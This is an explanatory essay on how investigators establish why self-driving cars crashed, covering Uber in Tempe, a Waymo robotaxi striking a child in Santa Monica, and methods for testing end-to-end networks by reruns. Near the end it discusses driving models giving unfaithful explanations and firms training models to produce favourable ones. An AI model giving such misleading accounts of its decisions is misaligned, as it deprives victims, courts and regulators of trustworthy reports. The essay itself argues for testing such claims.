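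The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's path while she was walking into it.

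Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the human operator to take over in an emergency. If the hardest braking Uber allowed couldn't prevent the collision, the software wasn't designed to brake hard to make the impact less severe.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds indicates that, given the software's braking limits, the wrong predictions did more harm than the pause. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² but needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate, so it needed about 42 metres to stop. The car was still that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the collision. At 1.2 seconds it was about 22 metres away, and braking at once within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35.

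The car slowed a little before the alarm because it planned to turn right at the next junction. If a driving model had written "slowing for the cyclist" at that moment, its explanation would have been false, even though it matched both the scene and the drop in speed.

The car kept going because its software predicted that a bicycle would stay in the next lane. This short explanation is true because the prediction, although wrong, helped produce the movement. Investigators could give it because the software had stored its classifications and predictions under readable names, and because they knew the rules that turned classifications into predictions.

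The operator's account was less reliable. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the driving software, and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet had logged no input for the last 19 minutes, and records showed that her phone was streaming a television show. She had an obvious interest in giving a favourable account, so her account may not have been a sincere error like those of typists and ball catchers.

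### What other software would have done

A log can't show on its own what would have prevented a collision. For that, investigators need to simulate alternatives.

Volvo's emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies thought the two radar systems might interfere, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, with 20 variations in the woman's speed and direction. The simulated car avoided her in 17, because slowing gave her time to get past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

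In Volvo's simulation, its system began braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software started its pause. This suggests that prompt, hard braking could probably have saved the pedestrian even that late, and that Uber's limits on braking were also an important cause. But Volvo was testing its own product and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, so the simulation is weaker evidence that the system would have detected her at night.

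Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. An earlier reaction is plausible because the new version kept an object's history when its classification changed, but the figure comes from Uber itself.

### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone.

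According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the robotaxi detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation five days after the collision. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) raises the question of whether the robotaxi used appropriate caution before the girl appeared. Braking speeds don't show whether it did. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

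The agency then sent Waymo a long list of requests, which Waymo restated in its reply. They included:

- video from at least 30 seconds before contact
- a synchronised display of the robotaxi's planned paths, the predicted paths of other road users, and their speeds
- every relevant test, simulation and analysis, including drafts
- an account of how the robotaxis detect school zones and groups of children
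- "a brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to the collision

If the robotaxi's behaviour wasn't fully understandable from the video, Waymo had to add displays of whatever else had influenced the decision. NHTSA therefore wanted the company to give reasons in words and to supply data for checking them.

Waymo's public statement contained much less. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that the company should share the video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

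### Waymo's simulated human driver

The 14 mph figure comes from simulating the same scene with a different driver, which Waymo calls NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, tested NIEON and Waymo's software on 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes. NIEON prevented 10 of the collisions and Waymo's software 12. The researchers, who all worked for Waymo, note that no real person is as consistently attentive as NIEON.

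They also state that NIEON inherits everything the robotaxi did before the conflict began, including its speed. This is a sensible way to compare reactions, but in Santa Monica it means the simulated human was already travelling at 17 mph when the girl appeared.

The published speeds show how much this matters. For a car that brakes at a constant rate b over a distance d,

(speed before)² − (speed after)² = 2bd

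Braking at a given rate over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. The robotaxi slowed from 17 to 6 mph, so that amount was 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking equally hard at the same spot would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling at √253 = 15.9 mph or less. At the 15 mph limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, the robotaxi would probably not have hit her. This is a rough estimate, because the speeds are approximate and a slower car would have reached the spot at a different time.

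If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², the human also needs to start braking only about a quarter of a second later to hit her at 14 mph instead of 6 mph. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the human response time used in Waymo's model. Peer review of the model doesn't show that Waymo applied it correctly to this collision.

Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would have responded to the school drop-off before any child ran out. He is right that NIEON leaves out this earlier response. He doesn't establish how slowly a careful driver would have gone, but a very small reduction in speed might have been enough to avoid the crash.

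Waymo (2026) has since introduced a successor, the Reference Driver, which can also simulate how a competent driver anticipates danger. The company developed it with Delft University of Technology and released research code for non-commercial use. Outsiders can therefore examine its assumptions, but they would also need the recorded scene to check a claim about a particular collision.

### A repair as a test of the diagnosis

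Another way to test a stated cause is to remove it and see whether the problem stops. In 2025, Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo changed the software, and according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, it finished installing the change on 17 November 2025 and decided in December to conduct a formal recall. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

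Most of the reported incidents happened after the change, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the recall had worked, in a query that covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo had validated the change before release, but it evidently didn't end the problem. This doesn't prove that Waymo's original diagnosis was wrong, because the later incidents may have had a different cause, and robotaxis that drive more miles will meet more buses.

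### Networks without readable judgements

Investigators could find "bicycle" and "next lane" in the Tempe data because one part of Uber's software passed such labels to another. Engineers can instead train a single network end to end to turn camera images into a path, without specifying what it should compute in between. Its internal state just before a collision may consist of many thousands of numbers, none of which stands for "bicycle". Waymo can meet NHTSA's request for the predicted paths of other road users only if its software makes such predictions in a form that Waymo can display.

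Engineers can add outputs that label pedestrians or give reasons, but the path may not depend on them.

Investigators would then have to rerun the network:

1. Restore the exact software version, the sensor data and anything the network held in memory, and check that it produces the recorded path.
2. Change one thing, such as removing the bicycle from the images, and see whether the path changes.
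3. Make other edits of a similar size that should not matter, to check that the network isn't just reacting to the editing.

The first step can fail if the network starts from random numbers, as many action experts do, and the recorder didn't save them. Investigators can then compare many runs with and without the bicycle. Suppose the car fails to brake in 80 of 100 runs with it and in 20 of 100 without it. By the formula that Bürger and colleagues applied to medical diagnoses, at least (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 75% of the failures with the bicycle would not have happened without it.

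The second step has the same problems as counterfactual tests on driving models. For example, the motion record can still reflect an object after someone has erased it from the images. Once the car takes a different path, its cameras would have recorded different images, so a longer rerun needs a simulator to generate them. The company usually has the only working copy of the network, so investigators depend on its cooperation.

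Investigators can also use reruns only to test causes that someone has thought of. In the Tempe case, they could see the repeated changes of classification in the log, but unlabelled numbers would give them no such lead.

### What the rules require

Current rules don't guarantee investigators everything they need for a rerun. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It requires the car to record events such as the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. In Tempe, investigators could have learned from such a record that the software didn't begin an emergency manoeuvre, but not that it had predicted a bicycle would stay in the next lane.

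A broader UN regulation on automated driving, which went forward for adoption in June 2026, adds a requirement for a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The regulation also requires audits of the manufacturer, tests, and reporting once the vehicles are in service. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 already has similar requirements for fully automated vehicles, including data recording.

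Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the standard of a careful and competent human driver. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. The government planned to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so in late 2026 Britain is still preparing for it.

US federal rules focus on what happens after a crash. In its Tempe report, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated vehicles to submit safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary. NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes. It was still in use in September 2026, when Waymo filed the report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo's own account describes how the vehicles moved but gives no details of the software's decisions.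 California requires autonomous vehicle manufacturers to certify that their vehicles store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. This data would help with a rerun if the software version were also available.

None of these rules requires the vehicle to give a reason in words. NHTSA's request for a brief explanation comes closest, but Waymo's engineers could answer it without any text from the robotaxi.

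### Reasons for victims and courts

There is a good case for requiring more than recorded data. Neither an injured child's parents nor a jury can learn much from a file of sensor readings. A company that controls both the data and the software also has a large advantage over anyone who sues it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, addresses part of this problem. It allows courts to order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a way that is easy to understand. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption.

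The EU's Court of Justice set a similar standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check. It held that the person assessed was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The ruling is about data protection rather than collisions, but it requires an explanation to be both understandable and faithful.

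A car's explanation of its decision may be understandable but unfaithful, so courts should treat it as a claim to be tested, as investigators did with the Tempe operator's statement. If courts accepted these explanations without testing them, companies would have an incentive to train their models to give favourable ones. An untested explanation can still be a useful lead, especially when investigators can't identify a possible cause from the network's internal values.

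Suppose the Santa Monica robotaxi had written "driving slowly because children are nearby". Investigators could rerun its software on the recorded approach to the school, with the other children and the crossing guard removed. If the software still chose 17 mph, their presence was probably not the reason for its speed. If it chose 25 mph, the stated reason would be correct, but NHTSA would still have to decide whether 17 mph was slow enough.
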